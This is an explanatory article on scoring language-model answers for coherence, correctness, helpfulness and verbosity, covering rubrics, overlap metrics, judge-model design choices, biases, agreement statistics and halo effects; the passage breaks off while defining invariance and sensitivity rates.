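# Evaluating generated text on coherence, correctness, helpfulness and verbosity

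## What is scored, and how

Developers evaluate a language model's writing by giving numerical scores to its answers to a fixed set of requests, called prompts. The scores matter most when someone changes the model by fine-tuning (training it further on a narrower set of examples), compression (shrinking it to run on cheaper hardware) or re-prompting (rewriting the standing instructions it receives before each request). Each change produces a model variant, which developers compare with the version it came from on the same prompts. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but most requests have no single right answer, so developers have to decide what counts as a good answer and how to score it.

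The scores in the resulting table can easily conflict. In *When Metrics Disagree*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on 5,000 synthetic patient-doctor conversations, then scored the original and fine-tuned models by two methods. BLEU and ROUGE, two long-established metrics, count the words and phrases that an answer shares with one prepared beforehand. For the remaining scores, GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which model had written them.

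| Score | Original model | Fine-tuned variant |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (0 to 1) | 0.0033 | 0.0216 |
| ROUGE-1 (0 to 1) | 0.1819 | 0.2211 |
| Helpfulness, graded by GPT-4 (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.15 |
| Accuracy, graded by GPT-4 (1 to 5) | 2.80 | 2.65 |

The fine-tuning raised BLEU and ROUGE scores, but GPT-4's grades stayed the same or fell slightly. Both models are several generations old and the test was small, but developers still see conflicting results like these. It is hard to decide which metric to trust without first defining exactly what each one measures.

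### Four qualities on one scale

"Helpful" and "coherent" are loose words in everyday use. One set of definitions that later work has often reused comes from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip company Nvidia. The researchers wanted to know what makes people prefer one answer to another. Earlier datasets recorded the preference without the reasons, so a model trained on them could learn merely to prefer longer answers. The researchers therefore had about 200 people in the United States rate answers on separate qualities, each from 0 to 4, using a rubric, which is a set of written criteria that describes every level of the scale. The dataset holds 37,120 rated answers.

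| Quality | What it covers | At 0 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | All pertinent facts, without errors | Everything is wrong, or the task is not attempted | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Consistency and clarity of expression | No sensible message comes through | Clear, free of contradictions, easy to follow |
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall | Misses what the user wanted | Fits the spirit of the request completely |
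| Verbosity | Amount of detail, relative to what the prompt asks for | As short as it can be | Lengthy, wordy or rich in extra detail |

(A fifth rating, complexity, records how much education the language demands of its reader.)

Correctness covers omissions as well as errors, so an answer with no false statements can still lose points. Coherence covers only how well the parts of an answer fit together. In one worked example that Wang and colleagues gave their raters, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a paragraph about blue light. One answer only copies the paragraph's first sentence, and it gets 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. Helpfulness is the overall rating, and in HelpSteer's data it correlates more strongly with correctness than with any other attribute.

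For coherence, correctness and helpfulness, 4 is the best score. The verbosity scale instead runs from terse to long-winded, and neither end is better. The guidelines for the dataset's successor, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), give an example. The prompt asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" scores 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness. A second answer makes the same point in a full sentence and scores 2 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness. Both get full marks for correctness and coherence.

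Verbosity is scored relative to what the prompt asks for, so two answers of the same length can get different scores if one prompt called for detail and the other did not. Under HelpSteer's guidelines, a score of 4 can reflect either repetition or "rich and insightful detail". For a later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told raters that verbosity should usually not directly affect which answer they prefer. Raters were to mark answers down on coherence for irrelevant detail and on correctness for missing information. They could use length only to choose between answers that were tied on everything else.

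Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, call helpfulness, correctness and coherence evaluative, and complexity and verbosity descriptive. They average only the evaluative scores to measure quality. The HelpSteer team was less careful about this distinction. They trained a model to write answers that matched the ratings given in its input, and by default they set all five ratings, including verbosity, to 4.

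### One question, three answers

Suppose the prompt is "Does water boil at a higher or a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level, and why?" A good short answer would be "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure there is lower." The three invented answers below each have a different fault.

- *Clear but wrong:* "Water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain, because the air pressure there is lower."
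- *Correct but muddled:* "Lower, the pressure being less, of the air, up there, and boiling goes with it so the temperature does too, go down I mean, on the mountain."
- *Correct but padded:* "Water is essential to life, and people have boiled it for thousands of years. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, because the air pressure there is lower. Mountains are also popular with hikers, who should always pack warm clothes. I hope this answers your question about water!"

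A rater who applied HelpSteer's levels might score them roughly as follows.

| Answer | Correctness | Coherence | Helpfulness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good short answer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Clear but wrong | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct but muddled | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but padded | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Averaging each row gives the padded answer 3.5 and the good short answer 3.25, because a higher verbosity score raises the average. Without the verbosity column, the short answer averages 4.0 and the padded one about 3.3.

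Convention partly determines which quality should lose the point for the hikers and their warm clothes. HelpSteer2's guidelines list irrelevant information as a fault of correctness, while those of HelpSteer3-Preference list it under coherence. The scales also differ, running from 0 to 4 in HelpSteer2 and from 1 to 5 in HelpSteer3-Preference. A coherence score therefore means little without its rubric, and scores from different rubrics are not comparable even if they share a label.

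Changing a model can also raise its score on one quality and lower its score on another. Wang and colleagues retrained their HelpSteer model several times, leaving out one rating each time. Without the helpfulness rating, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, rose from 0.5613 to 0.5754, while its score on MT-Bench, which they used to measure helpfulness, fell from 7.54 to 7.17 out of 10. They took this as a sign that training for helpfulness alone may make a model somewhat less correct. The evidence is weak, because these are single runs of a 2023 model and the gain in accuracy is small. Still, mixed results are not necessarily a measurement error, since a variant may have improved in one respect and got worse in another.

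### Overlap with a reference, or grading by a judge

The older way to score an answer automatically is to compare it with a reference, which is another answer to the same prompt, usually written by a person. Overlap metrics measure how similar the two are. BLEU and ROUGE match words and short phrases. BERTScore matches numerical representations of the words, so synonyms can also raise the score.

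If the good short answer about the mountain is the reference, a metric that counts recovered words would give the padded answer 16 out of 16, the clear but wrong answer 15, and the muddled one 8. The false answer would thus score almost as high as the padded true one and far above the muddled true one. Real metrics are more refined but share this weakness. *EmbGen* (2026), which scores fine-tuned models by overlap and by other means, warns that high overlap does not guarantee factual correctness. *Beyond Text Matching* (2026) reports that traditional metrics also underrate answers that mean the same as the reference but use different words.

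Word overlap with a reference solution is still some evidence that an answer is right when a good answer has to mention particular rules and concepts. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, human graders marked 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written them. Their marks correlated at 0.70 with BLEU and 0.68 with ROUGE, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Part of this correlation comes from the set-up, since the graders also worked from the reference solution.

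The newer method uses a judge model, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. The developer sends it the prompt, the answer and a rubric, and it returns a score. *CDR-Bench* (2026), for instance, uses HelpSteer2's definitions almost unchanged and has the judge rate each quality with a whole number from 0 to 4. As *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) points out, a judge's main practical advantage over BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore is that it can work without a reference answer. According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), many evaluations of question answering now use a judge with a reference answer, because overlap metrics work poorly for long and varied answers.

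A judge can try to tell "higher" from "lower" in the mountain example, but *Beyond Text Matching* found that judges rewarded fluent answers that nothing in the source supported. So when the two methods disagree, we can't assume that either is right. They still disagree on models newer than those in the medical study. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (October 2026), Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues had several systems turn structured facts into sentences. On two of three test sets, most reference-based metrics ranked an older fine-tuned model first, while two current judge models rated the newer, prompted systems as more faithful to the facts.

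### A score for one answer, or a choice between two

A human or machine judge can evaluate answers in two ways. In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie.

HelpSteer's raters scored answers individually, partly to reduce cost. Comparing every pair of *n* answers takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so ten answers need ten ratings but 45 comparisons. With only two answers per prompt, there is just one pair to compare, so individual scoring saves nothing. HelpSteer3-Preference's raters scored each answer and then compared the two on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so raters had to prefer one answer.

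The usual summary of pairwise comparisons is the win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's answer is preferred to the other's. Zhang and colleagues count a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / number of prompts

If a tie counts as half a win, a variant with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses on 100 prompts has a win rate of 60%. A rate of 50% means the two models are level. Either people or a judge model can supply the preferences. Volunteers ranked answers for the HelpSteer team, whose model had a win rate of 57.5% against Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

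Comparing answers in pairs and scoring them individually can make the same change look quite different. Zhang and colleagues trained a variant of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and had GPT-5.4 both compare its answers with the base model's and score them individually. Quality here is the average of the three evaluative scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Set of prompts | Quality, base model | Quality, variant | Variant's win rate |
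|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.788 | 0.792 | 59.2% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0 | 0.568 | 0.575 | 51.8% |
| WildBench v2 | 0.560 | 0.567 | 58.1% |

On AlpacaEval the variant wins clearly, yet its average score rises by only 0.004, less than a twentieth of a point on the judge's ten-level scale. On Arena-Hard the score rises by more, but the win rate stays close to 50%. The two measures can differ like this because a win rate counts how often the variant does better, however narrowly, and ignores the size of the improvement. A reader who saw only the 59.2% win rate would probably imagine a much larger improvement than the single scores suggest. GPT-5.4 also supplied the training signal, which calls for some caution, but the gains in quality held up under two judges that played no part in the training.

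### How one number misleads

Comparing texts on a single score can be misleading if the score measures something other than the intended quality, if text length affects it, or if the difference is too small to be meaningful. The medical study from the opening illustrates all three problems reasonably well.

The fine-tuned variant's BLEU score rose more than sixfold, and the rise is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.004). But the study used a single corpus of synthetic conversations, and a model fine-tuned on that corpus will pick up its phrasing, which raises the BLEU score. The rise is therefore good evidence that the variant now writes more like the corpus, but weak evidence that it would serve patients better.

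Length can affect either kind of score. BLEU penalizes answers that are too short, and *Judging Against the Reference* lists a bias towards longer outputs among the known faults of judge models. If fine-tuning on brief replies also makes a model brief, its grades may fall for that reason alone, even where every answer still contains what the patient needed to know.

The fall in helpfulness from 3.25 to 3.15 was measured on 20 questions. Sun and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.76, which means two equally helpful models would show a gap at least this wide about three times in four.

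## Scoring answers with a judge model and a rubric

The wording of GPT-4's instructions, the 1-to-5 scale and the decision to show it one answer at a time could all have affected its grades in the medical study. Anyone who builds a judge has to make these choices, and changing one can change the scores even when the answers stay the same.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) measured how large such changes are. They used 10 reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, as judges on two tasks. In one, the judges rated the sentiment or toxicity of more than 500 short texts that people had already rated from 1 to 7. In the other, they marked a model's answers to 600 hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, given the verified answers. Most judges did well, with average ratings typically within 0.11 points of people's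 and 96.5% of the exam answers marked correctly. Design mattered more for toxicity, the more subjective of the two ratings, so it may matter even more for a quality like helpfulness.

### Writing the criteria

A judge prompt can be very short. One in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks for a single number from 0 to 100 and lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as things to consider. A score of 70 from that prompt doesn't show which of the four fell short. Scoring each quality separately does, and the prompt for correctness might then look like this:

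> Score the answer's correctness from 0 to 4. Give 4 if every statement is accurate and nothing necessary is missing, 2 if the main point is right but there are errors or gaps, and 0 if the answer is entirely wrong. Use 3 and 1 for cases in between. Ignore style and length. Return only the number.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a minimal prompt, a prompt with a few examples, and a long prompt with detailed instructions and more examples. The long prompt improved agreement with people on toxicity from 0.910 to 0.941, where 1 is perfect, but made no difference on sentiment.

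On the exam answers, a more detailed prompt hardly changed how many errors the judges made, but it did change which kind. Leniency, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff define as the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer, fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the long one. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes only about 21 errors in 600 answers. With the minimal prompt it would wrongly accept about 17 answers and wrongly reject 4, and with the long prompt it would wrongly accept 11 and reject 10. The share of answers marked correct would therefore be about two points higher with the minimal prompt. A developer who rewrote the prompt between scoring the old model and the new one could easily mistake that difference for a real change in the model.

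The choice of judge model mattered even more, shifting leniency by up to 56.1 points, and no model was best under every design. Averaging the ratings of three different models brought the scores more than a third closer to people's ratings. Reducing reasoning made no measurable difference on the exam answers. The accuracy figures are probably a little too high, because most of the labels counted as correct came from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts.

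### Choosing a scale or a checklist

The range of a rating scale can affect scores even after they are converted to a common range. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges rated the same texts from 1 to 7, from −3 to 3, from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100. After all ratings were converted to the 1-to-7 range, changing only the scale still moved a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. This was mostly due to the −3 to 3 scale, where judges apparently treated 0 as "neutral", so a harmless sentence could get a 0, which converts to 4 out of 7. Without that scale, the toxicity ratings differed by only 0.07 points on average.

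The evidence on how fine a scale should be is mixed. In the same study, judges' scores were slightly closer to people's on the two finer scales, with an average error of 0.44 points per text against 0.55 on the coarser ones. But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the closest agreement on a scale from 0 to 5. They had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items, and measured agreement with a coefficient that reaches 1 when both groups give identical scores. Agreement was 0.853 for 0 to 5, 0.840 for 0 to 100 and 0.805 for 0 to 10.

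These results may not conflict, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, which means their 0-to-5 scale was not really coarse. The differences are also small. On MT-Bench, whose open-ended questions are closest to ordinary chat, the 0-to-10 scale did best, but agreement was weak on all three scales (0.47 to 0.57). Describing every level clearly and then keeping the scale fixed probably helps more than searching for the ideal range.

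A rubric can also be a checklist of yes/no items. For the question about boiling water on a mountain, it might ask:

- Does the answer say that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain?
- Does it give lower air pressure as the reason?
- Does it leave out everything that has no bearing on the question?

The clear but wrong answer fails only the first item, and the padded answer fails only the last, so the developer can see what went wrong. The muddled answer passes all three because no item covers clarity, and a checklist catches only the faults its author thought of. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared a checklist method called CheckEval with asking for one overall score in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, using four judge models on four sets of texts. The checklist agreed better with human scores in 9 of the 16 combinations, which is not a reliable advantage.

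### Showing the judge one answer or two

Single-answer scores are easier to reuse than pairwise results, because a developer can score a new variant and compare it with last month's scores without scoring the old answers again. Pairwise comparison can detect differences too small to change a score, but it can also produce a winner even when the two answers are nearly equal.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each. When the judges scored the answers individually, the two answers in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. In direct comparisons the judges still picked winners, but 13.6% of the verdicts went against the same judge's majority verdict on that pair, and for a few pairs the verdicts were split almost evenly.

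Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that this kind of inconsistency is a poor reason to reject a judge, because it occurs mostly between answers of nearly equal quality, where mistakes do little harm to an overall ranking. In two collections of human-rated texts, the usual consistency measures were only weakly related to how accurately a judge ranked the texts. This is reassuring for someone ranking ten very different models, but less so for someone comparing a model with a lightly changed variant, since most pairs of answers from those two models are likely to be close in quality.

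### Swapping the order

Many judges favour an answer because of its position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine companies on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They had the judges see each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. On MT-Bench the gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. (They also found little bias towards longer answers, though under only one rubric.)

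The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Any other result counts as a tie. A judge that always chose the first answer would then produce only ties, so its results would be useless but not misleading.

Judging each pair again with the answers swapped doubles the number of judge calls, and how much the order matters depends on the judge and the questions. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict after a swap on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs, but on 25.3% of pairs in JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on 3.8% of MT-Bench pairs and 2.2% of JudgeBench pairs.

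### Fixing the wording

Two instructions that mean the same thing can produce different verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two wordings. For example, one wording asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other asks whether it is "accurate".

Their Judge Sensitivity Score is the share of items on which a judge returns the same verdict under both wordings. It measures stability rather than accuracy, so a judge that is wrong both times still gets full marks. Judges also sometimes disagree with themselves when the prompt stays the same, and Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract this background noise:

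effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two runs of one wording

When Claude Haiku rated summaries for coherence, for instance, its ratings matched on 79.2% of items across the two wordings and on 99.8% across two identical runs. The difference is −0.206, so changing the wording changed about 21 more ratings per 100 items than repeating the run did.

| Task | What the judge decides | Average effect of rewording |
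|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct, yes or no | −0.057 |
| Preference | Which of two responses is better | −0.045 |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | −0.034 |

Coherence is the most sensitive of the four tasks, largely because its five-level scale gives a judge more ways to change its verdict than a two-level scale would. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the effect shrank by 59% to −0.074, only slightly larger than the effect for factuality. Most of the changed ratings had moved by a single level.

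The subtraction can also make an erratic judge look stable. One DeepSeek judge gave matching coherence ratings only 63% of the time, whether or not the wording changed, so the measured effect of wording was almost exactly zero. The averages in the table leave out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. They should still be read with some caution, because no independent rater has confirmed that the paired wordings require the same judgment. The authors withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark in which one instruction reversed the meaning of the answer.

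Developers should score the original model and the variant with exactly the same prompt, and store that prompt with the results.

### Setting the temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0 the model should always choose the most likely word. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports five scores per answer at each of three temperatures. The typical spread (standard deviation) among the five scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The average scores ranked the answers about equally well at all three temperatures.

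Temperature 0 therefore makes individual scores steadier, but not identical. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), averaging eight runs at temperature 0 raised a judge's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, which would have been impossible if all eight runs had been the same. At temperature 1, averaging raised accuracy more, from 71.7% to 81.5%. A developer who runs the judge only once should probably use temperature 0, while one who can average several runs may do better with a higher temperature. For Yagubyan's closely matched pairs, a majority vote needed 11 runs to reproduce the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

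Some reasoning models have no adjustable temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models reject a temperature setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts one but ignores it.

A judge model can be consistent and still biased, since one that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias but was also the most repeatable judge, at 0.992 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability, yet its position bias was 12.5 points.

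### Checking the judge against people

To find out whether a judge applies the rubric as intended, a developer needs people to score a sample of the same answers. The simplest check is raw agreement, the share of answers on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Raw agreement can be high even if the judge doesn't apply the rubric. If people accept 80% of the answers, a judge that accepts everything will agree with them 80% of the time.

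Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if both raters kept their overall acceptance rates but handed out verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose a judge and a person each accept or reject 100 answers:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
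|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 75 | 10 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 10 |

The judge and the person agree on 85 of the 100 answers, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. The judge accepts 85% of the answers and the person accepts 80%. By chance they would both accept 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 of the answers and both reject 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.71. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. If each had accepted half of the answers, kappa would have been 0.70 with the same 85% agreement.

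On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that judge models had 79% to 85% raw agreement with people, but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. The researchers attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. MT-Bench has three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie). If all three were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78.

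Ties probably account for much of the rest. The raw figures leave out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappas seem to include them. *MindTailor* (2026) cites earlier findings that two people agree on about 81% of MT-Bench comparisons without ties, but only 63% with them. By the same rough calculation, 63% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44, in the middle of the judges' range. So the judges may agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

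A good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th out of 21 on JudgeBench, where kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. MT-Bench tests whether a judge picks the answer people preferred, while JudgeBench tests whether it picks the correct one. Anyone choosing a model to judge correctness should therefore test it on that task, ideally with a sample of their own prompts.

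Plain kappa is too strict for rating scales because it penalizes a 3 against a 4 as heavily as a 0 against a 4. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-level gap counts 16 times as much as a one-level gap. A low value can still have a fairly harmless cause, such as a judge that ranks answers well but scores them lower than people do.

### Tying scores to evidence

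If a judge model gives only a score, such as 2, a reader has to reread the whole answer to check it. Hong and colleagues designed RULERS, a method that requires the judge to quote the passages that support its scores.

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist, which had 20 items in the authors' checks of this step. The checklist is then locked so that the judge applies the same one to every text.
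2. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes supporting sentences. A program checks that the quotes really appear in the text, and the marks for each quality are combined into a score.
3. A statistical model converts these scores to the human scale. The authors fit it on 200 texts that people have already scored.

The table gives the weighted kappa between human scores and those of GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. "Converted" means that direct scores also went through the third step.

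| Texts | Direct score | Direct score, converted | RULERS | RULERS without quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Sentences written from structured facts | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

RULERS scores agreed best with human scores on all four sets. Conversion explains part of the improvement, since it helped the direct scores too. The quotes seem to contribute little to accuracy, as removing them lowered kappa by only 0.02 to 0.05, which is within the margin of error. They are useful mainly because they let a person look up why an answer lost points. But a genuine quote does not prove that the judge drew the right conclusion from it, and quotes cannot show what an answer left out.

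The method also needs human scores for every new task, and on the argumentative essays it processed more than three times as much text as direct scoring. When the judge was a Llama model, scores from CheckEval's plain checklist agreed better with people's scores on summaries than the method's did. The RULERS prompt instructs the judge not to give every quality the same score unless it can justify doing so. This is a precaution against the halo effect, where one overall impression influences scores that should be separate.

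## Checking that separate scores measure separate qualities

A judge model can return four scores that all reflect one overall impression of an answer. A developer who sees helpfulness, correctness and coherence rise together may count three improvements where there was only one. Such scores lack what measurement researchers call discriminant validity, which means that scores for different qualities can move separately. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that early work on judge models mainly checked whether their scores correlated with people's. A judge model can pass that check on every quality without telling the qualities apart, because people's scores for different qualities also tend to rise and fall together.

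### How closely the human ratings move together

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 show how strong this tendency can be. The table gives each rating's correlation with helpfulness.

| Rating | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Helpfulness and correctness ratings nearly coincide. Correctness alone predicts 73% of the variation in helpfulness in HelpSteer and 89% in HelpSteer2 (the squared correlations). Wang and colleagues also explained 73% in HelpSteer when they used all four other ratings, so the other three add almost nothing to the prediction once correctness is known.

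Helpfulness and correctness scores overlap, so a rise in both is much weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Averaging them with coherence also gives about two thirds of the weight to whatever helpfulness and correctness share.

These correlations don't mean that a developer can drop one of the two scores, because they describe each dataset's answers as a whole, and a particular change to a model can still affect the two qualities differently. For example, the full-sentence answer to the yes-or-no question about the pop song lost a point for helpfulness but none for correctness. Even in HelpSteer2, predicting helpfulness from correctness typically gives an error of about 0.4 points on the 0-to-4 scale, which is larger than the difference between many variants and their originals.

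Coherence looks more separate from other qualities in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, partly because its scores hardly vary in HelpSteer2 and so cannot predict much. The average was 3.64 out of 4. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models wrote the newer answers and that most were coherent. Raters also agreed less about coherence than about helpfulness or correctness (a weighted kappa of 0.43, against 0.79 for each of the other two). *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a similar pattern for judge models, whose reliability on HelpSteer2 was 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence and 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity.

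Noise of this kind lowers a correlation. If the random errors in two scores are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

where reliability is the share of a score's variation that is not random error. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, two scores for exactly the same quality would correlate at only 0.57. A low correlation can therefore mean that two scores measure different things, or just that one of them is noisy.

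### Halo

A high correlation is also ambiguous. It may come from halo, as when a rater gives an answer a generous mark for correctness because it reads well. But strong models usually write answers that are both correct and clear, and weak models often write answers that are neither, so even a perfectly careful rater would produce correlated scores. HelpSteer2's raters gave each answer all five ratings, so halo may have contributed to the correlation of 0.94, but the correlation doesn't show how much.

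Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two causes. Twelve judge models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five competencies. A statistical model predicted every score from the quality of the essay, the difficulty of the competency and the judge's severity, meaning how low or high that judge scores on average. The residual is the difference between the actual score and the prediction. If a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on one competency also tends to do so on the other four, its residuals correlate. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average of these correlations.

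The judges averaged 0.26. Sunkavalli computed the same measure for trained human raters of two sets of English essays. It was close to zero on one set and 0.26 on the other, or 0.15 when pooled. The judges thus seemed to show more halo than the human raters, and the difference was slightly larger than the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance.

But the essays, the language and the scoring criteria all differed between the two groups. Sunkavalli therefore had judges score the same English essays as the people, on the same criteria, and found the opposite result when analysing all the scores together.

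| English essays | Halo, judge models (median) | Halo, judge models (range) | Halo, two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. Sunkavalli still regards the question as unresolved, with good reason. The people's scores were the same in both analyses, yet their halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when the judges' scores were included in the calculation. This may be because the judges far outnumbered the people, so the estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflected the judges' scores. A person who disagreed with the judges about a whole essay would then deviate in the same direction on every criterion, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli also ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result.

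The audit also tested a remedy by having six of the cheaper judges score essays again with a separate call for each competency. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. The test was exploratory and used one type of essay, but it compared the same judges on the same essays.

Separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that the cost rises by much less. They compared three current judge models with cheaper classifiers on nine sets of human-rated answers. They ran the judges both with separate calls and with a single call for all criteria, and their main conclusions were the same. Separate calls probably matter more to a developer who wants to know which quality changed than to one who only needs to know how accurate a judge is overall.

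### Criteria that collapse into one

Factor collapse occurs when several criteria correlate so strongly that they behave like a single score. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found it on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judge models compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict in the same call. Although the prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria, most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93.

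Conciseness was the most distinct criterion, but it had little influence on the overall verdict. An earlier paper led by Feuer, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), reports a similar pattern. Across the models compared, the judges' style scores correlated perfectly with their overall scores, while their conciseness scores correlated only weakly.

These are raw correlations, so they do not show how much of the overlap between scores comes from the judges. The models under comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. GPT-4 would come out far ahead on nearly any sensible criterion, so even a careful human rater's scores would probably correlate strongly across criteria. The correlations may be weaker when a developer compares a model with a lightly changed variant, because the two differ much less in quality.

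Feuer and colleagues also scored some criteria in isolation. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They take this as evidence that scoring everything in one call did not cause the collapse. This does not necessarily contradict Sunkavalli's result, because halo in individual scores could halve without changing the order of models that differ so much in ability.

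They then measured how much of each judge's overall verdict its own five criterion scores could explain. The scores explained 74% for GPT-4o-mini but only about 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Feuer and colleagues treat the unexplained part as a departure from the rubric. That seems too strict for GPT-4o-mini, since HelpSteer's four other ratings explained almost exactly the same share of people's helpfulness ratings. At 10%, though, the overall verdict doesn't summarize the criteria. DeepSeek's figure was low partly because the judge often failed to return a usable score, which then counted as a tie.

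Strongly correlated criteria can still be worth keeping, because one may reveal a fault that the others don't. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts at consulting tasks on five criteria. The scores seemed to reflect only two or three underlying qualities, so they should not count as five independent measurements. Yet each criterion added some information to the decision to accept or reject an attempt.

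### Staying put and moving

Correlations depend on which answers a developer happens to have. A more direct test is to edit an answer and see whether its score changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge has to meet two conditions. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the quality unchanged, and it should change after an edit that alters the quality. They measure each condition with its own rate:

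invariance (S) = harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged / all harmless edits

sensitivity (R) = meaningful edits that change the verdict / all meaningful edits

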